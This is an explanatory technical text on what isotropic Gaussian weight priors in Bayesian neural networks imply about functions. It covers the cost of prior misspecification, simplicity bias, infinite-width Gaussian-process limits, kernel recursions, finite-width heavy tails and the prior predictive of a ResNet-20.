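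Fortuin objects that the standard Gaussian prior forces the posterior onto a thin spherical subspace that seldom reflects useful knowledge. This shell is less restrictive than it sounds, because it fixes only the length of the weight vector. Two independent draws point in nearly perpendicular directions and lie about 735 apart. In a plain ReLU network with $L$ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by a positive $c$ multiplies the outputs by $c^L$, which changes how confident the predictions are but not which class comes first. Uncertainty estimates depend on that confidence, though, and with 20 layers, scaling the weights up by 10% makes the outputs 6.7 times larger.

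The shell also makes the choice of $\sigma$ a much stronger assumption than it is for a single weight. Its radius is $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so raising $\sigma$ from 1 to 1.01 moves it out by 5.2, about seven times the standard deviation of a draw's length. Two priors that differ by 1% in width therefore give draws with almost no overlap in length, although nobody has beliefs about weights that are precise to 1%.

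Wilson and Izmailov describe a related problem with small samples. The average of ten draws from a standard Gaussian in ten million dimensions lies about 1,000 from the true mean. For 270,000 weights, the distance is 164. This is only an analogy, because a Bayesian model average combines predictions, not weights, but they give it as one reason to sample from a sharpened posterior when compute allows only a few samples.

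### How small errors add up

Suppose that the good networks for some task have weights that follow independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1, and that the modeller's prior has standard deviation 1.1 for every weight. The cost of this error is the average amount by which the modeller's log density falls short of the correct one, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one weight, it is

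$$\ln 1.1 + \frac{1}{2 \times 1.1^2} - \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.0085 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is a unit of log-probability, and losing one nat divides a probability by $e \approx 2.7$. Losing 0.0085 nats reduces a probability by less than 1%, too little to notice. But the logs of independent probabilities add, so 270,000 such losses add up to about 2,300 nats. Draws from the modeller's prior lie about 571.6 from the origin, and the good networks lie about 519.6 from it. The same total gives the probability that a draw comes as close to the origin as the good networks, which is roughly $e^{-2304}$.

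Other small errors add up in the same way:

| Error in the prior | Nats per weight | Nats for 270,000 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations 10% too large | 0.0085 | 2,304 |
| Standard deviations 10% too small | 0.0119 | 3,219 |
| Means wrong by a tenth of a standard deviation | 0.0050 | 1,350 |
| Correlation of 0.3 within pairs of weights, treated as independent | 0.0236 | 6,366 |

A classifier that guesses uniformly among ten classes loses $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$ nats per image, or 115,129 nats on a training set of 50,000 images. A perfect classifier loses nothing, so this is the most that any network can gain over uniform guessing. Making every standard deviation in the prior 10% too large cancels 2% of that gain, as much as 1,000 images could provide. Making them 2.3 times too large would cancel about as much as all 50,000 images could provide.

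The prior and the likelihood scale differently because

$$\log p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \log p(w) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) - \log p(\mathcal{D}).$$

The log-posterior contains the log-prior once and a log-likelihood term for each of the $n$ training examples. Spread over 50,000 images, 2,304 nats is 0.046 nats per image, and over a million images it would be 0.002. This is why people usually expect data to overwhelm the prior. The argument holds for a network of fixed size, but people tend to train larger networks when they have more data. In a network of 27 million weights, the same 10% error would make a difference of 230,000 nats, twice the most that 50,000 images could contribute.

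These figures assume that a good network needs every weight to have the stated spread. A network with spare weights can leave them at whatever spread the prior gives them, at no cost, and many separate regions of weight space may contain good solutions. The true cost can therefore be much smaller. (Variational inference trades off this kind of cost against fit explicitly.)

When two networks give the same predictions on the training set, their likelihoods are equal however large $n$ is, so only the prior can make one more probable than the other.

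### Networks that generalise and networks that memorise

Carles Gelada and Jacob Buckman built an objection to Bayesian neural networks on this point. In a blog post that they later revised, Gelada and Buckman start from a 2017 result by Zhang and colleagues, who showed that neural networks can fit randomly labelled training sets perfectly. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a correctly labelled training set and $f^*$ the true function. Add some wrongly labelled examples to $\mathcal{D}$ and train a network until it fits everything. Call the result $f_{\text{bad}}$. It fits $\mathcal{D}$ as well as $f^*$ does, but it performs terribly on new inputs. Since both likelihoods on $\mathcal{D}$ equal 1, Bayes' rule gives

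$$\frac{p(f^* \mid \mathcal{D})}{p(f_{\text{bad}} \mid \mathcal{D})} = \frac{p(f^*)}{p(f_{\text{bad}})}.$$

Gelada and Buckman call a prior "generalization-agnostic" if it gives the two functions similar probability. The posterior then also gives them similar probability. The functions make contradictory predictions on a new input, and no amount of correctly labelled data reduces the uncertainty about which is right.

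The argument is valid, so the dispute is over whether Gaussian weight priors are agnostic. Gelada and Buckman suspect that they are, for two reasons. A Gaussian gives similar density to nearby weight settings, and training moves the weights only slightly from their starting point, whether the labels are right or wrong. Good and bad networks should therefore have similar prior density. They suggest that if Bayesian networks still perform well in practice, this may be because approximate inference never gets close to the true posterior. They label this part of the post speculation.

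The argument is weak where it moves from density to probability. As in the two-weight example, a function's prior probability is the total mass of all the weight settings that compute it. Two nearby points can have almost the same density but lie in regions of enormously different size, so similar density at $f^*$ and $f_{\text{bad}}$ is no evidence that the prior gives the two functions similar probability.

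Andrew Gordon Wilson defended Bayesian networks at the time and expanded his defence into a note, *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, where he argues that what distinguishes the approach is averaging over weights, not the prior. That does not meet the objection, because the prior helps determine how much each setting of the weights counts in the average. Wilson and Izmailov answer it more directly, arguing that a prior over parameters has no meaning in isolation and that, combined with the architecture, it puts most of its mass on structured functions. In one experiment they cite, passing CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional network raised the accuracy of a simple kernel classifier from 54% to 71%. Because the network's weights were random, the improvement came from the architecture.

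They also show that a model can fit random labels even if its prior strongly favours some functions over others. A Gaussian process with a standard smooth kernel, whose prior makes smooth functions by far the most probable, reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Its test accuracy was 10.4%, which is chance level, compared with 54.3% when it was trained on the true labels.

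Their most relevant experiment measures the marginal likelihood as they replace a growing fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. The link to Gelada and Buckman's argument comes from the definition of conditional probability. For a new input $x^*$ and two candidate labels $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{p(y^* = a \mid x^*, \mathcal{D})}{p(y^* = b \mid x^*, \mathcal{D})} = \frac{p(\mathcal{D},\, y^* = a)}{p(\mathcal{D},\, y^* = b)}.$$

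The right-hand side compares the marginal likelihood of the training set extended by label $a$ with that of the set extended by label $b$. Under an agnostic prior, a right and a wrong label would give about the same value. Wilson and Izmailov found that the marginal likelihood fell as they corrupted more of the labels, both for the Gaussian process and for a 20-layer network. This is evidence against an agnostic prior, but it isn't decisive, because they corrupted whole fractions of the labels and had to approximate the marginal likelihood, using a Laplace approximation around a trained solution for the network.

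### Random networks and simple functions

A more direct test is to draw weights from the prior many times and count how often each function appears. The problem must be small enough for the same function to appear repeatedly. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones. There are $2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$ such functions, almost all of which the network can represent.

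If all functions were equally probable, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, some functions came up again and again. The probability of the function with rank $r$ closely followed

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln(2^{128})} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\,r},$$

which gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. Extending the formula to all $2^{128}$ functions gives probabilities that range over 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can directly show only about ten of those, so most of the range is extrapolation. Changing the weight distribution from Gaussian to uniform, or changing its variance, had very little effect.

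Valle Pérez and colleagues then measured how complex each function was, mainly by how well a Lempel–Ziv compression method could shorten its string of outputs. All the high-probability functions were simple. Theory suggests an upper bound of the form

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b},$$

where $\tilde{K}(f)$ is the measured complexity and $a$ and $b$ do not depend on the function. An intuitive reason is that a network computes a constant function whenever one large bias outweighs everything else, whatever the remaining weights are, while an irregular string of outputs needs many weights to work together. Several other complexity measures gave similar results.

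The group also estimated the prior probability of real labels under a network. They turned image data sets into two-class problems with 10,000 training images, approximated the network by a Gaussian process, and used the marginal likelihood to calculate an upper bound on the expected test error. For a four-layer convolutional network, the bound was 13.4% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 48.5% on CIFAR-10 (photographs). These bounds imply a prior probability of roughly $e^{-1400}$ for the MNIST training labels and $e^{-6600}$ for the CIFAR-10 labels. A uniform prior over labellings would give either set a probability of $2^{-10{,}000} \approx e^{-6931}$. The log-probability of the correct labels is therefore higher under the network's prior than under the uniform one by thousands of nats for the digits, but by only a few hundred for the photographs, or about 0.03 nats per image.

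These experiments could not show that the preference for simple functions makes networks generalise, because that preference was nearly the same in every ReLU network. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the preference by using tanh networks, with ten layers of 40 units, on the same 128 inputs. As the width $\sigma_w$ of the Gaussian over the weights increases, a deep tanh network enters a "chaotic" regime, in which similar inputs produce unrelated outputs, and its preference for simple functions weakens. They trained networks on 64 of the inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64.

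There are $2^{64} \approx 2 \times 10^{19}$ functions that agree with all the training labels. A learner that picked one of these at random, which amounts to a fully agnostic prior in Gelada and Buckman's sense, did no better than chance on the test inputs. Networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ generalised well when the target function was simple. Networks with $\sigma_w = 8$ did significantly worse on the same targets and typically learned functions more complex than the target.

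The difference arises because a class of functions can hold most of the probability mass even when each function in it is very improbable. Even with $\sigma_w = 8$, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average function. But the number of functions grows roughly as $2^K$ with complexity $K$, so there were enough complex functions to hold most of the mass. With $\sigma_w = 1$, the probability of a function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, which cancels this growth, so the mass was spread almost evenly over levels of complexity. Simple functions therefore kept a substantial share of the mass, and the training data could then select among them.

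Mingard and colleagues tested this account by using the prior to predict what training would find. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs agrees with $m$ random training examples with probability about $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is 0.1% for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 64$. Multiplying this likelihood by the prior over complexity closely reproduced the complexity of the functions that gradient training found. Without this check, the difference between $\sigma_w = 1$ and $\sigma_w = 8$ could have been an effect of the starting point, because $\sigma_w$ also sets the starting weights for training. Test error also rose with $\sigma_w$ on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but those networks were too large to calculate the likelihood.

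For the default prior, the scaling of $\sigma_w$ matters. This literature usually gives each weight variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer, so unit variance for every weight in a layer with 40 inputs corresponds to $\sigma_w = \sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$, near the end of the range where tanh networks generalised poorly. A preference for simple functions also helps only if the target is simple, and both kinds of network performed poorly on very complex targets. A Gaussian prior over the weights of a suitable network therefore expresses a belief that the task's answer is probably simple, even if nobody chose it for that reason.

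### Sampled networks against trained networks

Evidence is mixed on how much of a network's success the prior can explain. According to the volume hypothesis, good solutions take up most of the prior mass among networks that fit the data. If so, a random draw from those networks should do about as well as a trained one. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes two earlier tests with opposite outcomes. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fit up to 32 training examples, and found that the resulting networks generalised worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets and found that typical networks with low training loss often did as well as trained ones or better.

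Pakman and colleagues examined the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes. They used convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, restricted each weight to $+1$ or $-1$, and made all settings equally probable. Every setting lies exactly $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, the radius of the Gaussian shell. Drawing networks until one fits 600 images would take far too long, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. It moves through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time, keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, and tends to avoid combinations it has already visited often. The final estimate gives the test accuracy of a typical network that fits every training image.

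For their smallest network, the test accuracies were:

| Training images | MNIST, typical sampled network | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, typical sampled network | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Fashion-MNIST is a similar data set of clothing pictures. Gradient descent was better in every case, but its lead shrank steadily with more data in five of the six combinations of network and data set. In the sixth, a deeper network on MNIST, the lead fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of the training method dominates when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

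These results count against both extreme positions. Even with three images per class, the typical sampled network was about three times as accurate as guessing, which gets 10%, and an agnostic prior could not achieve this. But the prior left 5 to 14 points of accuracy unexplained at 600 images, and 21 to 30 points at 30 images. Attributing everything that trained networks can do to the prior therefore overestimates it, most of all on small data sets, where the prior matters most.

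Networks with two-valued weights may differ from those with Gaussian weights, and 600 images is still a small training set. Pakman and colleagues also measured only single networks, not the averaged predictions of many sampled networks that a Bayesian would use. That average can be more accurate than the typical network when the networks' errors differ.

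## What an isotropic Gaussian prior over weights implies about functions

Counting how often each function comes up works only for very small problems. For larger ones, we can use probability theory to describe the prior over functions directly, and the description is simplest when the layers are wide.

### One hidden layer

Take the network with one hidden layer again,

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{M} v_j\, h_j(x), \qquad h_j(x) = \phi(w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

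and draw every weight independently from a zero-mean Gaussian. For a fixed input $x$, the $M$ terms of the sum are independent random numbers with the same distribution, because each hidden unit has its own weights. Each term has mean zero, since $v_j$ has mean zero and does not depend on $h_j(x)$. Its variance is $\sigma_v^2\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)^2]$, where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the outgoing weights. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many such terms is approximately Gaussian.

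The same argument works for several inputs at once. The outputs at $x_1, \dots, x_k$ form a vector, which is again a sum of $M$ independent vectors and tends to a multivariate Gaussian. The covariance between the outputs at two inputs is

$$K(x, x') = \sigma_c^2 + M\sigma_v^2\, \mathbb{E}[h(x)\,h(x')].$$

As the layer grows, the random function tends to a Gaussian process with mean zero and kernel $K$. Neal proved this in his 1994 thesis, but his proof did not give a usable formula for the kernel. Williams derived one for certain activation functions in *Computing with infinite networks*, which made it possible to compute predictions for a network with infinitely many hidden units in time that grows with the cube of the number of training examples.

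The variance of the outgoing weights has to be proportional to $1/M$ so that $M\sigma_v^2$ stays fixed as $M$ grows. Otherwise the variance of the output grows without limit. Neal's (2012) lecture notes, *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, illustrate this with random functions of one input between −1 and 1. The outgoing weights have standard deviation 4 for a single hidden unit and $4/\sqrt{100} = 0.4$ for 100 units, so the functions have the same vertical scale in both cases. If the standard deviation had stayed at 4, the functions with 100 units would have been ten times as tall.

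The variances of the input weights and hidden biases also affect the function. In Neal's example, the input weights have standard deviation 7 and the hidden biases 3. The first determines how wiggly the function is, and the second determines the range of inputs over which the wiggles occur. Multiplying both by 5 gives much rougher functions, and dividing both by 5 gives slowly varying ones. A modeller who has a view on how fast the output should vary can therefore use it to choose the width of the prior on the input weights, although that width doesn't indicate what value any particular weight should have.

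The Gaussian shape of the prior matters much less than its variance. Fortuin notes that any independent prior with finite variance leads to a Gaussian process in this limit. The distribution of the outgoing weights enters $K$ only through $\sigma_v^2$, so replacing the Gaussian on those weights with a Laplace distribution of equal variance would not change the limiting prior over functions. If the weights have infinite variance, a few units contribute a noticeable share of the output however wide the layer is, and the limit is an α-stable process instead of a Gaussian process.

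### Unit variance at width 1,000

An isotropic Gaussian prior with $\sigma = 1$ keeps the variance of each weight at 1 however wide the network is, so the output variance grows with width. In a ReLU network without biases, with one hidden layer of 1,000 units and an input vector of length 1, the weighted sum entering each hidden unit is a standard normal variable. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so each unit's output $h(x)$ has $\mathbb{E}[h(x)^2] = 1/2$. The network's output therefore has variance $1{,}000 \times 1/2 = 500$ and standard deviation 22.4.

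Suppose the network is a two-class classifier that turns $f(x)$ into a probability with the logistic function. That probability is between 5% and 95% only when $f(x)$ is between −2.94 and 2.94, which happens in about 10% of draws. So a modeller who chose $\sigma = 1$ to be vague has in effect assumed, before seeing any labels, that there is about a 90% chance that the right classifier is more than 95% confident about this input.

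Output variance grows exponentially with depth. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2021) shows that a network with standard normal weights and $L$ hidden layers of $M$ units has an output variance of $(M/2)^L$ for an input of length 1. Three hidden layers of 1,000 units give a variance of 125 million. The small digit classifier mentioned earlier has two hidden layers of 100 units, and a ReLU network of that shape would have a variance of 2,500, or a standard deviation of 50, before counting the biases.

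The usual fix is to give each weight a variance of $2/M$, where $M$ is the number of units feeding into it. The 2 makes up for the half that the ReLU discards. This is called He scaling, after a rule for initialising weights in ordinary training. Noci and colleagues generalise it so that the modeller can choose the output variance $\sigma^2$ directly and give each weight after the first layer a variance of $\tfrac{2}{M}(\sigma^2)^{1/L}$. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) also divides the weight variance by the width of the previous layer, and treats the remaining constants as part of the hypothesis the modeller is testing. Under any of these rules, layers of different widths need different weight variances, so the prior no longer has one $\sigma$ for all weights.

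### The kernel of a deep network

The argument for one hidden layer extends to more by working upwards. Once the values in one layer are fixed, each unit in the next layer is a sum of those values with independent Gaussian weights, so it is exactly Gaussian. Its covariance between two inputs is an average over the units below. When the layer below is wide, that average hardly varies from one draw to the next, and we can replace it with its expected value. Give each weight variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to its layer, and each bias variance $\sigma_b^2$. Then

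$$K^{(1)}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x \cdot x'}{n_0},$$

$$K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z)\,\phi(z')\big],$$

where $n_0$ is the number of inputs to the network, and $z$ and $z'$ are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and the variances and covariance given by $K^{(\ell)}$. The output of a network with $L$ hidden layers has the kernel $K^{(L+1)}$.

For ReLU units the expectation has a closed form, which Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, credit to Cho and Saul. Set $\sigma_b = 0$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, which is He scaling without biases. The variance $K^{(\ell)}(x,x)$ is then the same in every layer, because $\mathbb{E}[\text{ReLU}(z)^2]$ is half the variance of $z$. Only the correlation between the two inputs changes. If it is $\rho$ in one layer, in the next it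 is

$$\rho' = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2} + \rho\,(\pi - \arccos\rho)\Big).$$

Start with two inputs at right angles to each other, so that $\rho = 0$. The first hidden layer gives $1/\pi \approx 0.32$. Putting 0.32 back into the formula gives 0.49, and so on:

| Hidden layers | Correlation between the outputs | Chance that both outputs have the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.32 | 60% |
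| 2 | 0.49 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 71% |
| 4 | 0.68 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 84% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 95% |

The last column uses the standard result that two zero-mean Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$ have the same sign with probability $1 - \arccos(\rho)/\pi$. If the sign of the output determines the class, a random network with 50 hidden layers puts these two completely dissimilar inputs in the same class 95% of the time.

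The weight variance does not affect this table, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without biases only rescales its outputs. The correlations depend on the depth, the activation function and the angle between the inputs. Photographs stored as non-negative pixel values already have a positive correlation as inputs, so they start further down the table.

### Why deep prior functions go flat

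A correlation near 1 between all pairs of inputs means that the function takes nearly the same value everywhere, apart from a factor for the input's length in the ReLU case. Each layer receives only the output of the layer below, so inputs that have become similar reach the next layer as similar vectors. The ReLU formula then makes them more similar, since $\rho'$ is larger than $\rho$ whenever $\rho$ is below 1. The gap $1-\rho$ closes slowly, roughly in proportion to $1/L^2$, so a ReLU network with three or four hidden layers is still far from flat.

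With tanh units the collapse can be much faster. In *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020) drew random functions of one input from tanh networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers. They gave the weights standard normal priors and divided each layer's sum by the square root of the previous layer's width, which amounts to $\sigma_w = 1$. As they added layers, the functions turned into horizontal lines. They add that a fixed Gaussian prior can be a problem, especially for deeper networks, but isn't always one.

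The kernel recursion explains the speed. In a wide network, each hidden layer multiplies the mean squared slope of the function by

$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(z)^2\big].$$

If the biases also have unit variance, the variance of $z$ settles at about 1.46 and $\chi$ at about 0.4. Going from 2 layers to 8 therefore divides the mean squared slope by roughly 250, and a typical slope by about 16. Each bias adds a random constant, so the outputs don't shrink to zero and the lines lie at different heights.

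For ReLU with He scaling, $\chi$ is exactly 1, so the collapse is slower. For tanh with a large $\sigma_w$, $\chi$ exceeds 1 and slopes grow with depth, which is the chaotic regime of the simplicity experiments above. A tanh network with 1,000 units per layer and unscaled standard normal weights has $\sigma_w = \sqrt{1000} \approx 32$, well inside this regime. A standard normal prior on the weights can therefore produce nearly constant functions or rapidly oscillating ones, depending on whether the code divides the weights by the square root of the width.

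### What the infinite-width limit loses

The Gaussian process limit makes exact Bayesian inference possible. Neal's lecture notes give the formulas for regression with Gaussian noise. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the training labels $y$, $k$ the vector of covariances between those labels and a new label $y^*$, and $v$ the variance of $y^*$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[y^* \mid y] = k^\top C^{-1} y, \qquad \text{Var}(y^* \mid y) = v - k^\top C^{-1} k.$$

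The kernel determines $k$, $C$ and $v$ without using the labels. The mean is a weighted sum of the labels, and the variance does not depend on them. The labels therefore cannot change which inputs count as similar. In an ordinary image classifier, training makes hidden units respond to useful features such as edges or wheels, so photographs of two different cars end up closer together in the hidden layers than they were as raw pixels. An infinitely wide network with this prior does not learn such features.

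The loss occurs even in the exact posterior. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) prove in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that the network's posterior over functions converges to the posterior of the limiting Gaussian process. They checked this on a small data set by rejection sampling, which gives exact samples from a finite network's posterior by drawing weights from the prior and keeping each draw with probability proportional to its likelihood.

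This happens because, when $M$ hidden units contribute equally to the output, each needs to change only very slightly for the sum to fit the data. In the linear network discussed earlier, knowing the slope exactly gave each unit's two weights a covariance of only $\beta/M$, which goes to zero as $M$ grows.

Noci and colleagues attribute the limited practical use of infinitely wide networks mainly to their weaker empirical performance. Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, mention work suggesting that finite networks do better because they adapt their internal representations. But Fortuin reports that a related kernel, which describes wide networks trained by gradient descent, can outperform the network it comes from when data are scarce.

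Under an isotropic Gaussian prior, the outputs of a network become independent functions in the wide limit, even though they share the same hidden units. Each output has its own weights on those units, so the outputs are uncorrelated at any width. In a finite network they still depend on each other, because large hidden values make all the outputs large together. In the wide limit they are jointly Gaussian, and uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi, 2025) lists this independence among the drawbacks of independent Gaussian weights, and studies a prior in which all the weights leaving a hidden unit share one random scale. Under that prior, the outputs remain dependent in the wide limit and the kernel is random, so the model can still learn about the kernel from the data.

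In the Gaussian process limit, convolutional networks also lose the effect of weight sharing, the reuse of each filter across the image, if their last layer gives every position its own outgoing weight, as many do. Those weights are independent, so the covariance between the outputs for two images is a sum over positions, and each term compares the two images at the same position. In the layers below, the covariance at one position depends on covariances at matching positions in the patch underneath. Weight sharing affects only the covariances between different positions, which never enter the kernel, so the limiting Gaussian process is the same whether the network shares its filters or has a separate filter for every position.

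For example, two images might each contain one bright dot, in places far apart. In a network with one convolutional ReLU layer and no biases, no position responds to both dots, so the prior covariance between the two outputs is zero. A finite network can still benefit from weight sharing, because a filter that learns to detect the dot on the left also detects it on the right. In the infinite limit the filters don't learn, so this advantage disappears unless the network averages each filter's responses over all positions before the last layer. With averaging, if both dots are away from the borders, the two images give exactly the same output, so the correlation is 1.

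### Networks of finite width

At finite width the prior over functions is not quite Gaussian, and for a linear network we can calculate by how much. Take $L$ hidden layers of $M$ units with no activation function, one output and an input of length 1. Give the first layer's weights variance 1 and all later weights variance $1/M$. Once the last hidden layer $h^{(L)}$ is fixed, the output is exactly Gaussian with variance $\lVert h^{(L)} \rVert^2/M$. This variance is itself random. Each hidden layer multiplies it by an independent factor $R_\ell$, the average of $M$ squared standard normal variables, so

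$$f^2 = z^2 \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} R_\ell,$$

where $z$ is standard normal. Each $R_\ell$ has mean 1 and variance $2/M$, which gives $\mathbb{E}[R_\ell^2] = 1 + 2/M$. Since $\mathbb{E}[z^4] = 3$ and $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = 1$, the kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are, is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f^4]}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]^2} = 3\Big(1 + \frac{2}{M}\Big)^L.$$

A Gaussian has kurtosis 3. Width pushes the value towards 3, and depth pushes it up exponentially. Noci and colleagues derive the same formula, and show that for ReLU networks the 2 becomes a 5. The number of active units varies from draw to draw, which makes the random factor of each layer more variable. For ReLU networks, the formula gives:

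| Hidden layers | Width 10 | Width 100 | Width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 3.05 |
| 10 | 173 | 4.9 | 3.15 |
| 50 | 1.9 billion | 34 | 3.85 |

The ratio of depth to width largely determines the shape of the output distribution. If depth $L$ and width $M$ grow together with $L = \gamma M$, Noci and colleagues show that the moments of the output approach those of a Gaussian variable multiplied by an independent log-normal one, with kurtosis $3e^{5\gamma}$. This mixture closely matched their 10,000 draws from networks of width 100 and depths from 1 to 50. At depth 50, where $\gamma = 0.5$, the log-normal factor has a median of 0.54 and exceeds 2 in about one draw in twenty. Most networks from this prior therefore have small outputs, and a few have very large ones.

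Vladimirova and colleagues had earlier described the far tails. For ReLU-like activations and Gaussian weights, the value $u$ of a unit in layer $\ell$ satisfies

$$P(|u| \ge x) \le a\,\exp\!\big(-x^{2/\ell}\big)$$

for some constant $a$, up to the scale of $u$, and no faster rate of decay holds. The tail is Gaussian in the first layer and exponential in the second, and it decays like $\exp(-\sqrt{x})$ in the fourth. Bounded activations such as tanh are exempt, because the values of their hidden units cannot be large. The later paper by Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard gives a more accurate description of the same tails.

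This result holds at every finite width, but it matters less for wide networks. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan observe in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks* that the output of a linear network with one hidden layer of $M$ units has the distribution of a sum of $M/2$ independent Laplace variables. The tail of that sum is exponential for any $M$, but with 1,000 units it starts to look exponential only around $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ standard deviations from zero, where draws almost never land. The Gaussian process therefore accurately describes the prior at a single input for wide, shallow networks, while heavy tails matter for networks that are narrow or very deep.

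A single narrow layer is enough to produce heavy tails. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan calculated the prior for a linear network with hidden layers of 100, 2 and 100 units, and found it closer to that of a uniformly narrow network than to that of a wide one. The kurtosis formula, applied layer by layer, gives $3 \times 1.02 \times 2 \times 1.02 \approx 6.2$, against 3.2 if the middle layer also had 100 units. They also found an exact expression for the prior of a ReLU network, which is a mixture of the priors of linear networks, one for each possible number of active units in each layer. One component is a spike at zero, for draws in which a whole layer is inactive and the network outputs zero. This happens in 74% of draws for a network with ten hidden layers of three units each.

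Other researchers start from the Gaussian process and add small corrections. *Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks* (Lu, 2023) uses an Edgeworth expansion, which multiplies the Gaussian density by a polynomial with small coefficients, to derive a non-Gaussian posterior for regression. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan show that no finite-order correction of this kind can reproduce the heavy tails, because a Gaussian density times a polynomial still decays like a Gaussian. The corrections therefore suit wide networks, where the tails hardly matter.

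For linear networks, a random output scale may help. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) solves the case of noise-free data exactly for any width and depth. It finds that wide, very deep linear networks with a prior chosen independently of the data give the same predictions as shallow networks whose prior has been tuned to the data. One plausible reason is that a deep network's prior covers many output scales, so the posterior can favor those that fit the data, whereas a wide, shallow network has a single scale that has to be chosen well.

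More recent work shows that the tails of deep ReLU networks can also be too light. Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, study the classical problem of estimating $p$ unknown means from one observation of each with unit-variance noise. Using the observations themselves as estimates gives an expected total squared error of $p$ whatever the true means are, and no method has a smaller worst case. Coulson and Wells use the distribution of the $p$ outputs of a random ReLU network at one fixed input as their prior for the means. With fixed weight variances, the resulting Bayesian estimate has an expected total squared error above $p$ for some values of the means.

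This happens because, in a network with $d$ layers of weights, the prior's tails decay like $\exp(-c\,r^{2/d})$ at distance $r$ from zero, which is slower than a Gaussian but faster than any power of $r$. When the true means are large, the prior pulls the estimates too strongly towards zero. Putting a suitable prior on the output variance removes the problem for $p \ge 5$. The setting is idealised, with a single input, so the result does not show how large the effect would be in a real regression, but it suggests that fixing the output scale in advance is a mistake even when the scale is reasonable.

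### A ResNet-20 before training

These calculations mostly concern fully connected networks with one or two inputs. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) examined the prior predictive of a network used in practice, to test Wilson's argument that a simple prior over weights can be enough when the architecture suits the task. They drew the weights of a ResNet-20 from $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$, averaged the network's predicted class probabilities over the CIFAR-10 training images, and repeated this with new draws of the weights.

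Each network drawn from the prior put most of its probability on the same few classes, whatever the image. One network might label nearly every picture a frog or a truck, and the next might favour two other classes. Averaged over 100 draws, the probabilities were close to 10% for each class.

The near-uniform average is no evidence that the prior is sensible, because symmetry guarantees it. The isotropic Gaussian treats all ten outputs alike, so averaged over infinitely many draws, every class gets exactly 10% for every image, with any architecture and any $\sigma$. The difference between a good prior and a bad one lies in how the predictions for different images go together. Compare two priors that both give each class 10% for any single image:

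- Every image gets its own class, independently of all the others.
- One random class applies to all the images.

Under the second prior, the first label determines all the others. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so two random images share a class only about 10% of the time, and the second prior is badly wrong about how often this happens. The ResNet-20 prior is much closer to the second prior than to anything a person would believe about photographs.

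The kernel recursion suggests why. Depth makes the outputs for different images strongly correlated, so one draw of the weights gives similar scores to all of them. A large output variance then turns small differences between class scores into near-certain predictions. This explanation is only partial for a ResNet, because its layers add their output to their input, which changes the recursion. Wenzel and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with He-scaled priors, which keep the output variance under control, so the correlation seems to matter more than the variance.

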